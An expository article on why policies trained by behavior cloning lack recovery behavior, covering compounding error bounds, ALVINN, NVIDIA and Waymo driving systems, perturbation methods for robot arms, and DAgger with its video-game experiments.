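# Loss of recovery behavior in policies cloned from expert demonstrations

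## What copying an expert leaves out

Behavior cloning trains a machine to do a task by having it copy an expert. Someone records pairs of what the expert observed and what the expert did next, and a learning algorithm fits a model that predicts the action from the observation. Robots and self-driving cars have learned this way since the late 1980s, and language models learn to continue human text in a closely related way. The method needs few resources and often works well. But experts rarely get into trouble, so the recordings contain few examples of getting out of it. A model that copies them very accurately may still respond badly to its own first small error, which then leads to another. Engineers have tried several remedies, based on different ideas of what the recordings lack. The model may have to train on the expert's mistakes, or it may need only the situations that follow a mistake,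 each paired with the right response.

In a car that has to stay in its lane, a camera films the road, and at every step a rule called a policy turns the image into a steering angle. The human driver is the expert, the model in training is the learner, and the number of steps in one run is the horizon, T. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) divides cloning into four stages: collecting the expert's demonstrations, choosing a form for the model, choosing a loss function that measures the gap between predicted and demonstrated actions, and adjusting the model's parameters until the loss is small. The model does not drive the car during any of these stages.

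### A small training error and a failed run

Suppose the model disagrees with the driver on 1 in 100 of its training images. The usual check is to count disagreements on recorded drives held back from training. If the rate there is also about 1 in 100, the model has not merely memorised its examples, which would be enough in ordinary prediction. But both rates were measured on images from drives with a human at the wheel, and once the model steers, its own actions determine what the camera films next.

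The situations in the training data differ from those the learner meets when it acts for itself, a mismatch called covariate shift. This leads to compounding error, in which total error grows because each error makes the next more likely or larger. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes the problem in these terms for current robots, whose small errors carry them into states that are unlikely under the expert's demonstrations.

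*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a learner that drives a car in a video game, using a linear formula to compute the steering angle from the screen image. The car soon leaves the road because its steering affects the images it receives next, unlike a program that labels photographs, where a mistake on one has no effect on the next. When the car steers slightly wrong, the next image is from nearer the edge of the road. Few training images look like that, so another error is more likely, and the car moves closer still to the edge. Bagnell reports that a linear predictor is adequate for this task, so the formula is not too simple. It is not overfitting either, because the held-out error is close to the training error, and even a very large training set does not help.

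Extra information can make the gap worse. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a car approaching a yellow light, driven by a policy that receives its own previous action as an input. Drivers who are braking mostly keep braking, so the previous action predicts the current one almost all the time, and the held-out error is very low. But if the car brakes once by mistake, that action becomes the next input, and the policy keeps braking. Other researchers had attributed such failures to the model misidentifying the causes of the driver's actions. Spencer and colleagues argue that all the relevant variables were observable in the published cases, and that the failure is an especially visible form of covariate shift.

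### Two cars with the same training error

A toy model with two states, in the lane and out of it, shows how large the effect can be. The car starts in the lane and drives for 100 steps. At each step, a car in the lane leaves it with probability 0.01.

Suppose that it never comes back. After t steps it is still on the lane with probability 0.99ᵗ, so the expected number of steps off the lane is the sum of 1 − 0.99ᵗ for t from 1 to 100:

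100 − 99 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 100 − 62.8 = 37.2

Now let a car that is off the lane return with probability 0.5 at each step. Write pₜ for the probability of being off the lane after t steps, with p₀ = 0. Then

pₜ = 0.01 × (1 − pₜ₋₁) + 0.5 × pₜ₋₁ = 0.01 + 0.49 × pₜ₋₁

Within a few steps this settles at 0.01/0.51, or about 0.0196. The sum over 100 steps is 1.94, slightly less than 100 × 0.0196 = 1.96 because the first few values are lower.

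So one car spends about 37 steps off the lane and the other about 2, and their training errors are identical. On the lane, where all the driver's images come from, each car goes wrong once in a hundred steps. Everything that separates them happens off the lane, and no figure computed from the driver's recordings can reveal it. Other chances of returning fall in between:

| Chance of returning, per step | Expected steps off the lane, run of 100 | Run of 200 |
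|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.2 | 114.3 |
| 0.01 | 28.7 | 75.9 |
| 0.1 | 8.4 | 17.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 3.9 |

Doubling the length of the run doubles the time spent off the lane for the car that reliably returns and triples it for the car that never returns.

### Where the square comes from

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, gave the classical worst-case bound for this kind of growth. In the notation of Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, J(π) is the total cost that a policy π runs up over T steps, where no step costs more than 1, and J(π*) is the expert's total. The error ε is the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits. Then

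J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the learner can make a first mistake. The other comes from how long a mistake lasts. If the learner never recovers, an error at step 10 of 100 spoils the remaining 90 steps. Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal (2025) write this as a sum in *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL*, notes from a Carnegie Mellon course. An error at step t has probability ε and spoils at most T − t further steps, and adding this up over the run gives ε × T(T − 1)/2. For the car, this is 49.5. The exact answer, 37, is lower because the sum also counts departures by a car that has already left.

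With these numbers T²ε is 100, which is uninformative because 100 is already the maximum possible for a run of 100 steps. The bound becomes useful when ε is well below 1/T, where the quadratic growth is easy to see. If the chance of leaving the lane at each step is 0.0001, a car that never returns spends an average of 0.50 steps off the lane in a run of 100 and 2.00 in a run of 200, four times as many. A car that returns with probability 0.5 at each step averages 0.02 and 0.04, which is only a doubling.

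Some problems really do reach quadratic growth. Ross and colleagues cite one that Kääriäinen published in 2006, in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. During training it always receives the correct previous item; at test time it receives its own last output. The expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹)/(4ε) + 1/2

This is the same two-state sum, with the chance of recovery equal to the chance of a slip, as in the second row of the table. With ε = 0.01 and 100 items, it gives about 29 mistakes, compared with the one mistake expected from the training error rate.

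Plain cloning often does far better than the worst case, though. If the model can represent the expert's policy exactly and the data are plentiful, ε can fall towards zero, leaving almost no error to compound. Spencer and colleagues found that the standard benchmarks of the time were easy in this way, and that cloning solved them. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that cloning with a logarithmic loss avoids the quadratic growth under certain conditions, including a deterministic expert whose policy the model can represent. Error also grows only linearly when an expert labels the states the learner reaches and can recover from the learner's errors. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) covers continuous control, where errors can instead grow exponentially.

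### Mistakes, off-course states and recoveries

It would seem natural to conclude that the learner needs imperfect data. But "imperfect data" runs together things that have opposite effects.

Suppose a driver's attention lapses and she lets the wheel go slack. The car drifts over the line, and she notices and steers back. The car's position over the line is an off-course state, a situation that arises through an error and that clean demonstrations rarely or never contain. Letting the wheel go slack is a mistake action, which leads into an off-course state. Steering back is a recovery action, which leads from that state to situations the demonstrations cover. Plain cloning weights all the recorded state-action pairs equally, so a model trained on this drive learns, to some extent, to let the wheel go slack in the middle of the lane, as well as to steer back when the car is over the line.

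In the two-state model, copying the mistakes raises the chance of leaving the lane, while copying the recoveries raises the chance of returning. If a batch of careless drives doubles the chance of leaving, from 0.01 to 0.02, and raises the chance of returning from 0 to 0.5, the expected time off the lane falls from 37 steps to 3.8. It would have fallen to 1.9 if the policy had copied only the recoveries. For a policy that could already return with probability 0.5, the same drives would only increase the time off the lane. These figures are invented, but they show how imperfect data could help one policy and harm another.

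To learn recovery, a policy needs examples of off-course states and the actions that correct them. The mistake itself matters only because it takes the car over the line. A gust of wind, a shifted camera image, or the learner's own bad steering with a human ready to take the wheel can do the same. Bagnell describes a version of the last approach in which the policy drives the first steps and the teacher then takes over. The policy learns to recover by copying what the teacher does next, so the teacher never has to make an error.

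Spencer and colleagues formalize this. Let C be the largest ratio, across all states, of how often the learner visits a state to how often the expert does. If the expert visits every state at least occasionally, C is finite, and the expected number of disagreements with the expert is at most TCε. This bound grows with T instead of T², although a large C can make it just as bad in practice. If the learner reaches a state that the expert never visits, C is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The lapse of attention was useful here because it put the region beyond the line into the data.

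### Why people keep only the best demonstrations

Many engineers nonetheless discard their worst demonstrations, for good reasons. Cloning copies what the expert did, even when the expert was trying to do something else. A learner that imitates flawed demonstrations perfectly will reproduce the flaws, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) points out. Robot demonstrations commonly come from people operating an arm remotely, and *Quality over Quantity* (2026) lists human errors, operational constraints and uneven skill among the things that degrade such recordings.

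Filtering out unreliable demonstrations can substantially improve a policy. In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on demonstrations of mixed quality, ran it, and trained a classifier to tell its successful runs from its failures. They used the classifier to discard unreliable demonstrations, and the policy they trained on the remainder had a success rate 15 to 35 percentage points higher. *CUPID* (2025) reports that selecting demonstrations by intuitively plausible measures of quality sometimes did worse than picking them at random.

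The choice of filter affects whether examples of recovery stay in the training data. A simple method in the textbook by Gammelli and colleagues ranks whole recorded runs by their total reward and keeps the top k percent. If time over the line reduces reward, the inattentive driver ranks below a colleague who never drifted, and the filter may discard her entire drive, including the correction. The same textbook describes a finer method that weights single actions by their advantage, meaning how much better an action is than the average action in the same state. Steering back could keep a high weight under this method, which compares it with the other things a driver might do once over the line.

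Another reason for copying experts has more to do with trust than with skill. If every example shows competent and decent conduct, developers may hope that the trained system will stay within what good humans do. This hope is reasonable in situations like those the demonstrators faced, because training pushes the model's actions towards theirs. That reason doesn't apply in states no demonstrator visited, because the training loss contains no term for them.

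*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no learning method can always infer what the expert would do in states missing from the demonstrations. The paper constructs a task in which the expert's action in each of those states is chosen uniformly at random, so the demonstrations carry no information about it and no method can do better than guess. At each step, the probability of reaching such a state is at least roughly the number of states divided by the number of demonstrations, whatever the method.

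Recovery is easier on real roads than in this construction. An image from slightly left of center looks much like one from the center, and a neural network may well extend the right response to it, so a car trained on clean drives can sometimes steer back from a small drift. Whether it can recover from a large drift has to be tested, because held-out error doesn't measure this. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a policy's success when it runs depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states it encounters. A good driver who drifted over the line would steer back, but a model trained only on her best drives has no example of her doing so and may keep the wheel straight.

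## ALVINN and later systems that compute recovery examples from clean demonstrations

A policy trained on clean drives has no examples of steering back after crossing the lane line, but an engineer can sometimes compute them. Dean Pomerleau did this around 1990 at Carnegie Mellon University with ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network). The network steered a modified Chevrolet van, the Navlab, using a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels. The image fed five hidden units, which fed 30 output units representing steering directions from sharp left to sharp right.

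Pomerleau first trained ALVINN on 1,200 artificial road scenes, which took about six hours of computer time to generate. The scenes didn't always resemble the real road, so a network trained on gentle curves steered poorly on a sharp one. He then switched to training "on the fly", in which a person drove the van while the network trained on the live camera images, with the driver's current steering direction as the correct answer.

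In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990), Pomerleau pointed out that because the person driving keeps the van in the center of the road, the network "will never be presented with situations where it must recover". He also expected that after many similar images from a long straight stretch, the network would lose what it had learned about curves and steer straight ahead everywhere.

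### Why the driver did not swerve

In *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving*, a later chapter on ALVINN, Pomerleau writes that he first considered having the driver swerve during training, so that the recording would include steering back to the center, but rejected this as impractical. Someone would have to switch learning off while the driver steered away from the center and on again for the return, or the network would also learn to swerve off the road. The driver would also have to swerve in many circumstances, which would take a long time and be dangerous in traffic.

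Pomerleau needed off-center views and the steering that returns the car to the center, but not the driver's turn away from it. He could compute the views and the steering without anyone leaving the lane.

### Fourteen shifted copies of each image

In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), Pomerleau described the procedure as a repeating cycle. The software makes 14 shifted copies of a camera image, seven to the left and seven to the right in steps of 0.25 m, so that the van appears up to 1.75 m from its actual position. It shifts the nearby ground at the bottom of the image more than the distant ground at the top to preserve the perspective. It then computes a corrected steering direction for each copy.

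The original scene and its 14 copies replace 15 older scenes in a buffer of 200, and the network makes one training pass over the whole buffer. Ten of the replaced scenes are those with the lowest error, which keeps a long straight stretch of road from filling the buffer with similar scenes. The other five are chosen at random. Pomerleau added the random replacement because the driver occasionally steered wrongly for a moment, and the mislabeled scenes would otherwise accumulate. ALVINN's data therefore contained a few of the expert's mistakes, which Pomerleau tried to remove.

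The network needed about 50 of these cycles, which took roughly five minutes with a person driving at 4 miles per hour and produced about 50 camera images and 700 shifted copies. It could then drive on parts of the road it had never seen, at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. The 1990 version differed slightly, with random shifts of up to 1.25 m and random rotations of up to 6 degrees.

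The corrected steering direction comes from a simple rule, pure pursuit, which the later chapter spells out. The person is steering along an arc that will bring the van to some point T, a distance l ahead, and the rule assumes that T lies in the center of the road. From the shifted position, the correct steering is the arc that also ends at T. Suppose that driving straight ahead for the distance l would leave the van a distance d to one side of T. The radius r of the new arc then satisfies (r − d)² + l² = r², which gives

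r = (l² + d²) / 2d

If the person is driving straight and the copy has a sideways shift but no rotation, d is the size of the shift. At 20 miles per hour, the van covers 20 m in a little over two seconds. With l = 20 m, a shift of 0.25 m requires an arc with a radius of about 800 m, and a shift of 1 m requires a sharper arc, with a radius of about 200 m.

Pomerleau found that looking two to three seconds ahead gave stable driving at speeds from 5 to 55 miles per hour. He also compared the rule with measurements of people driving at 50 km/h, who corrected a 1 m sideways displacement along arcs with radii between 511 and 1,194 m. The radius computed by the rule fell within that range. The label for a shifted image combines the driver's steering, which determines where the van should end up, with a geometric calculation of the arc that takes it there.

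The images were harder to get right than the labels. A shifted copy includes a strip of ground that the camera never filmed, and the software has to fill it in. An early version used the nearest visible ground, which smeared the painted lines sideways. The smear's length was closely related to the correct steering direction, so the network learned to steer by it. Real camera images have no smear, so the network drove badly. Pomerleau then filled the strip along lines parallel to the van's original heading. This cut the average steering error on 100 real images by 37%, from 3.5 output units to 2.2.

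Shifting an image does not change the surroundings it shows. On one dirt road with a ditch along its right side, ALVINN learned to steer mainly by the ditch. When the van drove the other way, with the ditch on its left, it swerved from side to side. Shifted copies of the training images could not have prevented this, because the ditch is on the right in all of them.

Neither the 1990 nor the 1991 paper reports how a network drove after training on live camera images without the shifted copies. ALVINN therefore shows that the method can work, but not how much its driving depended on the computed recoveries.

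### Side cameras in NVIDIA's 2016 system

Twenty-five years later, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at NVIDIA used the same idea with a far larger network in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016). They had about 72 hours of ordinary driving and kept only the stretches where the driver stayed in a lane. They wrote that a network trained on the human's driving alone would let the car drift slowly off the road.

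NVIDIA's data-collection car carried three cameras behind the windshield. The left and right cameras filmed what a central camera would see if the car were off-center, so the engineers had real images for those two positions and no missing areas to fill in. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), a later account of the project, describes a preliminary check in which a network learned to tell which of the three cameras an image came from. A network could therefore determine the car's position in the lane from the image.

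For other shifts, and for all rotations, the software transformed the image from the nearest camera. It treated everything below the horizon as flat ground, which distorted cars, poles, trees and buildings, though Bojarski and colleagues did not find this a serious problem for training. They drew the shifts and rotations from a normal distribution with twice the standard deviation they had measured in human drivers. The steering label was the command that would return the car to the desired position and heading within two seconds.

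On a typical drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns onto another road. It also drove 10 miles on a multi-lane highway without a human taking over. In their simulator tests, Bojarski and colleagues counted each intervention as six seconds, and at that rate 98% means one intervention every five minutes. As with ALVINN, there was no comparison with a network trained on the center camera alone.

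### ChauffeurNet, with and without the computed examples

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) ran this comparison at the self-driving company Waymo. Their model receives a drawing from above of the road, the other vehicles and the intended route, and predicts the car's path over the next two seconds. Because the input is a drawing, the software can move the car in it without distorting anything. The training data consisted of about 60 days of continuous human driving.

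To make an off-course example, the software takes a recorded stretch of driving and keeps its start and end fixed. It moves the midpoint by up to half a meter along each axis, turns the car there by up to 60 degrees, and fits a smooth curve through the three points. It discards curves that are too sharp to drive. The network learns to follow the curve from the displaced midpoint back to the recorded path. Bansal and colleagues gave these examples a tenth of the normal weight in training so that the network would not learn to veer off course.

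A curve computed like this may run through a parked car or over a curb, because the calculation doesn't account for obstacles on the way back to the lane. Bansal and colleagues kept such curves on purpose, because their human drivers had never crashed and the recordings contained no collisions. Since the computed targets can be wrong, they added several losses, including ones that penalize a predicted path for overlapping another vehicle or leaving the road. In the final version, they dropped the imitation target for a random half of the training examples and used only the added losses.

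The team tested five versions in a simulator, with 20 scenarios for each situation. In one situation the car started off-center and at an angle as it approached a curve. In another it had to pass a car parked at the side of the road.

| Version | What it adds | Recovers from an off-center start | Hits the parked car |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | cloning only | never | about half the time |
| M1 | displaced examples | at lower speeds | about half the time |
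| M2 | added losses | at lower speeds | about half the time |
| M3 | half weight on imitation | always | about half the time |
| M4 | imitation ignored for a random half of examples | always | 10% |

M0 failed to recover in all 20 attempts, although it drove well in simple cases such as following a lane or stopping at a sign. M1, which differs only in that its training included the displaced examples, recovered in the half of the scenarios with lower starting speeds. This is direct evidence that training on computed off-course states can produce recovery behavior in a policy that has none. In half of its training examples, M0 was given only the car's current position, as a safeguard against the problem in the yellow-light case, where a policy continues its past motion. That problem is therefore unlikely to explain M0's failure.

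The displaced examples had no visible effect on how the policy handled the parked car. Only M4 passed it reliably, but M4 did worse than M3 behind a slow vehicle, where it twice tried to pass too aggressively and grazed the left edge of the road. With 20 scenarios per situation, small differences between versions mean little, but the difference between never recovering and always recovering is large enough to trust.

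Bansal and colleagues also measured the usual held-out error on 10,000 examples of human driving. M0 had a lower error than M4, although M4 drove far better. On displaced test examples, M0 had larger errors than M1, which agreed with the simulator results. A test set can therefore detect missing recovery behavior if it includes off-course states. Waymo later ran M4 in a real car, where it handled turns and stop signs, but Bansal and colleagues judged it not yet fully competitive with conventional motion planning.

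### Training on the policy's own drift

In these three systems, engineers decided in advance how far off course the examples should be. Pomerleau chose steps of 0.25 m, and Waymo chose half a meter and 60 degrees. A trained policy may go wrong in other ways, such as slowly running up behind another car. Closed-loop fine-tuning instead lets the policy drive in a simulator and trains it on the states it reaches. Several driving projects of 2026 rely on this method, but it hasn't replaced plain cloning. *CRAFT* (2026) still describes end-to-end driving policies as trained largely by imitation, close to the states that experts visit.

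On-policy data from a simulator provides the states to train on, but each state still needs a correct answer. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026), a paper on predicting vehicle paths, lets the model's own predictions drift and uses the recorded vehicle's future as the target. This recorded future serves the same purpose as the point T in ALVINN. It presumably becomes a worse target the further the car has drifted, since a path that suited the original position may be impossible or dangerous from the new one. Two related methods, CAT-K and RoaD, also fine-tune on a model's own runs, but they assume that those runs stay near the expert's path.

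Reinforcement learning doesn't need a recorded correct action because it scores what happens after the policy acts. But according to *OPTED* (2026), it typically takes orders of magnitude more interaction than supervised learning, and a policy that drives from camera images needs a computationally demanding rendered view at every step. OPTED therefore fine-tunes the policy with a teacher that works without rendered images. CRAFT scores alternative futures from states the policy has visited, then corrects the scores using real closed-loop runs.

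Some newer systems combine Pomerleau's method with other sources of training data. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapts openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in scenes reconstructed from recordings. Some of its training data is ordinary human driving. Other examples shift the car from its recorded position and use the recorded future path as the target, much as ALVINN did. The remaining off-course states come from the policy's own runs. For some of these, a teacher provides a path to imitate. The others have no target path, only penalties for crossing road edges or hitting other vehicles.

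### Robot arms with disturbed joint readings

Park and Lee (2026), in *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?*, use recorded demonstrations to train a robot arm to recover from errors. Their policies predict an action chunk, a sequence of 20 actions that the robot carries out without taking a new observation. Their method, PARS (Perturbation-Augmented Recovery Supervision), adds a random error to the arm's sensed joint positions and gripper state at a recorded moment. The policy predicts a chunk from this altered reading, and the training loss compares only the last ten actions with the demonstration. The first ten have no target, which leaves the policy free to choose how to return to the demonstrated motion.

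Suppose a joint is at 30° and the demonstrator turns it by 1° per step, so that it reaches 50° at step 20. PARS changes the starting reading to 33°. The loss still requires the joint to be at 41° at step 11, 42° at step 12, and so on through step 20. Starting from 33°, the joint must turn 8° over the first 11 steps instead of 11°, and the loss does not specify how to spread the 3° difference over those steps. PARS uses no recorded or computed recovery path and assumes only that the arm can rejoin the demonstrated motion by step 11.

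Training continues on the undisturbed recordings as well. With f(o) for the chunk predicted from the true observation o, f(õ) for the chunk predicted from the disturbed one, and a for the demonstrated chunk, the full loss is

loss = ℓ(f(o), a) + λ × ℓ(last ten steps of f(õ), last ten steps of a)

where ℓ measures the mismatch and λ sets the weight of the recovery term.

Engineers have long added noise to a policy's inputs during training. The ordinary version keeps the old target for every step, which teaches the policy to produce the same motion whatever the reading. That is sensible if the sensor is wrong and the arm is where it should be, but if the arm is out of place, the policy has to react to the difference. Park and Lee show that, for small errors and a squared loss, PARS leaves the policy free to react to the reading in the first ten steps and discourages it from reacting only in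 the last ten.

Both approaches were tested on 51 simulated manipulation tasks from the RLBench benchmark. Each policy learned one task from 100 demonstrations and then made 50 attempts at it. The table gives average success rates in percent.

| Policy | No disturbance in training | Ordinary input noise | PARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-matching policy | 58.0 | 60.0 | 66.9 |
| Streaming Flow Policy | 49.8 | 46.7 | 61.6 |
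| Transformer policy | 57.4 | 59.3 | 67.7 |
| ACT (transformer-based) | 58.8 | 60.0 | 68.2 |
| Diffusion Policy | 47.6 | 46.2 | 56.0 |
| KDPE (diffusion-based) | 53.5 | 56.7 | 60.2 |

PARS raised the average by 7 to 12 percentage points, while ordinary noise changed it by at most about 3 points in either direction. Some of the gain over the undisturbed policies may come from tuning, because Park and Lee searched for the best disturbance settings separately for each task, and a policy trained without disturbance has no such settings. They also tuned the ordinary noise per task, so comparing the last two columns is fairer, and there PARS does better for all six policies. All results come from a single random seed.

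Park and Lee also checked whether the arms recovered. They collected joint positions where the undisturbed policies had strayed furthest from the demonstrations, and had each policy predict its next 20 steps from there. Without PARS, the predicted motion generally led further away. With PARS, it ended closer to the demonstrations for four of the six policies. The other two, both diffusion-based, still moved away, but much less than without PARS.

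The experiments used no cameras or physical robots. A camera would complicate the method, because an altered joint reading would not match an unaltered image of the arm. Park and Lee also acknowledge that ten free steps may be too few for a large displacement.

### Where the right answer comes from

A computed state is useful as a training example only if the right response to it is known. A formula gives the response for a car in a lane, and the later part of the demonstration is often good enough for an arm moving through free space, but most tasks have neither source of responses.

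One possible substitute is to learn how the world responds to actions and compute corrective labels from that. CCIL, a 2024 method, does this with a learned model of local dynamics. In Park and Lee's tests, it succeeded in 1.2% of attempts, compared with 0.5% for plain cloning. However, both policies predicted a single action at a time, and none of the six single-step methods in that comparison reached 10%, so the result is better evidence about single-step policies on these tasks than about the quality of the labels.

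Tasks that involve contact are especially difficult. In *Physically Grounded Data Generation for Robust Bimanual Policy Learning*, Dai, Chang and colleagues (2026) study robots that handle objects with two arms. A small change in an object's position can alter when the hands touch it and how hard they push. So a geometrically shifted motion may look right but fail, and training on it would teach the policy a wrong response.

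The PGDG method finds the labels by trial in a physics simulator. It generates many variations of a single demonstration, runs each one to the end, and keeps those that pass a yes-or-no test of success. It favors successful motions that strayed noticeably from the demonstration but stayed within the range from which the robot usually recovers, and it removes near-duplicates. For a few risky states, it also searches for better actions, again checking that the whole task succeeds.

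On a box-rotation task, policies trained on this data succeeded 93% of the time in simulation and 82% on a real robot. Policies trained on geometrically shifted copies of the demonstration succeeded 38% and 35% of the time. Those copies varied where the box started but contained no deliberate deviations along the way, so the difference reflects both the added recoveries and the physical checking.

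PGDG doesn't require the demonstrator to make mistakes, but it needs a simulator that reproduces contacts accurately and a way to test for success. Without these, engineers can still generate any number of off-course states, but the demonstration may not show how to recover from them. For example, if a box has slipped out of a robot's grip, returning the arm to its demonstrated path will close the gripper where the box no longer is.

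## DAgger and the learner's own mistakes in two video games

The expert may know the right response to an off-course state even when neither a formula nor the rest of a demonstration gives it. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) is a procedure for asking the expert. In the version that Ross and colleagues published in 2011, the learner runs the task and makes its own mistakes, and the expert gives the right action for every state the learner reached.

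### The algorithm line by line

DAgger needs an expert who can say which action to take in new states, so old recordings alone aren't enough. It trains one policy per round, π₁, π₂ and so on.

1. Start with an empty dataset D and any policy π₁.
2. In round i, run the task. At each step, carry out the expert's action with probability βᵢ, and otherwise the action that πᵢ chooses.
3. For every state visited, record the action the expert would take there, even if the learner's action was the one carried out.
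4. Add these pairs to D and keep everything from earlier rounds.
5. Train πᵢ₊₁ on all of D by ordinary behavior cloning.
6. After N rounds, return the policy that does best in validation.

The mixing weight β usually starts at 1, so the expert controls the entire first round and π₂ is a plain cloned policy. The simplest version sets β to 0 after that. Other versions reduce it gradually, for example by halving it each round, because early policies make many errors and reach states that a better policy would never reach. The theory only requires that the average of β over all rounds tends to zero.

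Line 3 keeps the learner's mistaken actions out of the data, but DAgger still collects the off-course states they lead to and the expert's recovery actions. Suppose the learner steers right in the middle of the lane, where the expert would go straight, and the car drifts to the right edge. D gains the examples "middle of the lane, go straight" and "right edge, steer left", but not "middle of the lane, steer right".

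Line 4 matters because a policy trained only on the latest round could lose what it had learned in earlier ones. When all the data is kept, each new round makes up a smaller share of the total, a twentieth by round 20, and Duisterhof and colleagues explain that training should therefore stabilize. The theoretical term is no-regret learning, meaning that the average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight.

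Ross and Bagnell had proposed two other methods in 2010. One of them, forward training, learns a separate policy for each time step. It trains a policy for step 1, runs it, collects the expert's actions for the states it reaches, trains a policy for step 2 on those actions, and so on. Every policy trains on the states it will encounter, but a run of 1,000 steps needs 1,000 policies, and the procedure can't stop early.

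SMILe (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning) starts with the expert in control and gives a share of the decisions to a newly trained policy in each round. Each decision is then made by a policy chosen at random from all of them, good and bad. With Ross and colleagues' setting, the first trained policy still makes about 11% of the decisions after 20 rounds, while the newest makes less than 2%.

### Karts, obstacles and handwriting

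Ross and colleagues compared the methods on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space. When a kart falls off the edge, the game puts it back in the middle of the track. A person gave the correct steering with a joystick. The learner was a linear formula that set the steering five times a second from the colors of a screen image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Each of the 20 rounds added one lap of data, or about 1,000 examples.

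Extra laps driven by the expert did not improve the cloned policy, because the laps were nearly identical and later ones added almost nothing about how to recover. SMILe did somewhat better, but its policy still fell off the track about twice per lap after 20 rounds. DAgger's policy almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, so it could compute the exact consequences of each move. The learner used a description of the screen to decide which of four buttons to press. Each round provided 5,000 examples from randomly generated stages, and the score was the average distance Mario covered before he died, finished the stage or reached the 60-second time limit.

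The planner always made Mario jump well before he reached an obstacle, so its recordings never showed him right up against one. The cloned policy often jumped too late and left him stuck there. More data from the planner did not help. Under DAgger, Mario also got stuck in the early rounds, but the planner then labeled those moments with the buttons that would free him, and later policies learned to press them.

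Stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. DAgger's policy covered an average of 2,980 units with β set to 0 after the first round and 3,030 with β halved each round, or about 70% of a stage in both cases. The cloned policy covered much less. Ross and colleagues suspect that halving did slightly better because its data was more varied. At five decisions a second, a stuck Mario can generate 300 nearly identical examples before time runs out, while a completed stage yields about 150. An occasional button press by the expert can free him. But too much help slowed learning, and when β shrank by only a tenth per round, the policy was still improving at round 20.

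They also applied DAgger to reading handwritten words one letter at a time. A model that classified each letter separately got 82% of the characters right. Adding the previous letter as an input raised accuracy to 83.6% when the model always received the correct one in training. DAgger, which trained the model on its own guesses of the previous letter, raised it to 85.5%. The gain is smaller than in the games, probably because a wrong guess changes only a small part of the next input. DAgger also needed no new labels here, since the correct letter is the same whatever the model guessed before it. Training a language model with teacher feedback on its own text is similar, except that the right continuation depends on what the model has already written.

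### What one wrong action costs

DAgger's advantage over the T²ε bound depends on whether the expert can repair the learner's errors. The proof swaps the learner for the expert one step at a time. Let L stand for a step that the learner takes and E for a step that the expert takes. In a run of three steps, the difference between their total costs is

J(LLL) − J(EEE) = [J(LLL) − J(LLE)] + [J(LLE) − J(LEE)] + [J(LEE) − J(EEE)]

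because the terms in between cancel. The two runs in each bracket differ at a single step. In the middle bracket, the learner takes step 1 in both runs, so both arrive at step 2 with the same probabilities of being in each state. The learner then acts in one run and the expert in the other, and the expert takes step 3 in both. If the learner and the expert choose the same action at step 2, the two runs cost the same. If they choose differently, the learner's action adds at most some amount u.

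So u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Each bracket is at most u times the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert at that step. A run of T steps has T brackets, and if ε is the average probability of disagreement, adding them up gives

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

This ε is an average over the states the learner visits, whereas the ε in the T²ε bound is an average over the expert's states. Plain cloning reduces only the error on the expert's states. DAgger trains on the learner's states, and Ross and colleagues prove that after enough rounds, for a suitable loss function, at least one of its policies does nearly as well on the states it visits as the best single policy could do on all the data collected. If the chosen type of model can't represent the recoveries, even that best policy may have a large ε.

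The two-state model of a car in its lane shows what u does. There, u is the expected number of steps off the lane after one wrong action, with the expert steering from then on. Suppose ε is 0.0001:

| Expert's chance of returning, per step | u in a run of 100 | uTε in a run of 100 | u in a run of 200 | uTε in a run of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.20 |
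| 0.01 | 63.4 | 0.63 | 86.6 | 1.73 |
| 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 200 | 4.00 |

If the expert can return quickly, u stays at 2 however long the run is, but if even the expert can't return, u equals T and the bound is T²ε again. Duisterhof and colleagues compare a wide, flat field, where a wrong step does little harm, with a narrow mountain ridge, where it may be fatal. On the ridge, asking the expert about states halfway down doesn't help, so the learner has to avoid the wrong step.

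DAgger may settle on a policy that fails badly, because it counts disagreements with the expert and treats them all alike. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, describe a car on a road beside a cliff. Once the car has gone over, the expert goes straight, which is easy to imitate. A policy that drives off the cliff at step 1 of 100 and then agrees with the expert for the other 99 steps has an ε of only 0.01.

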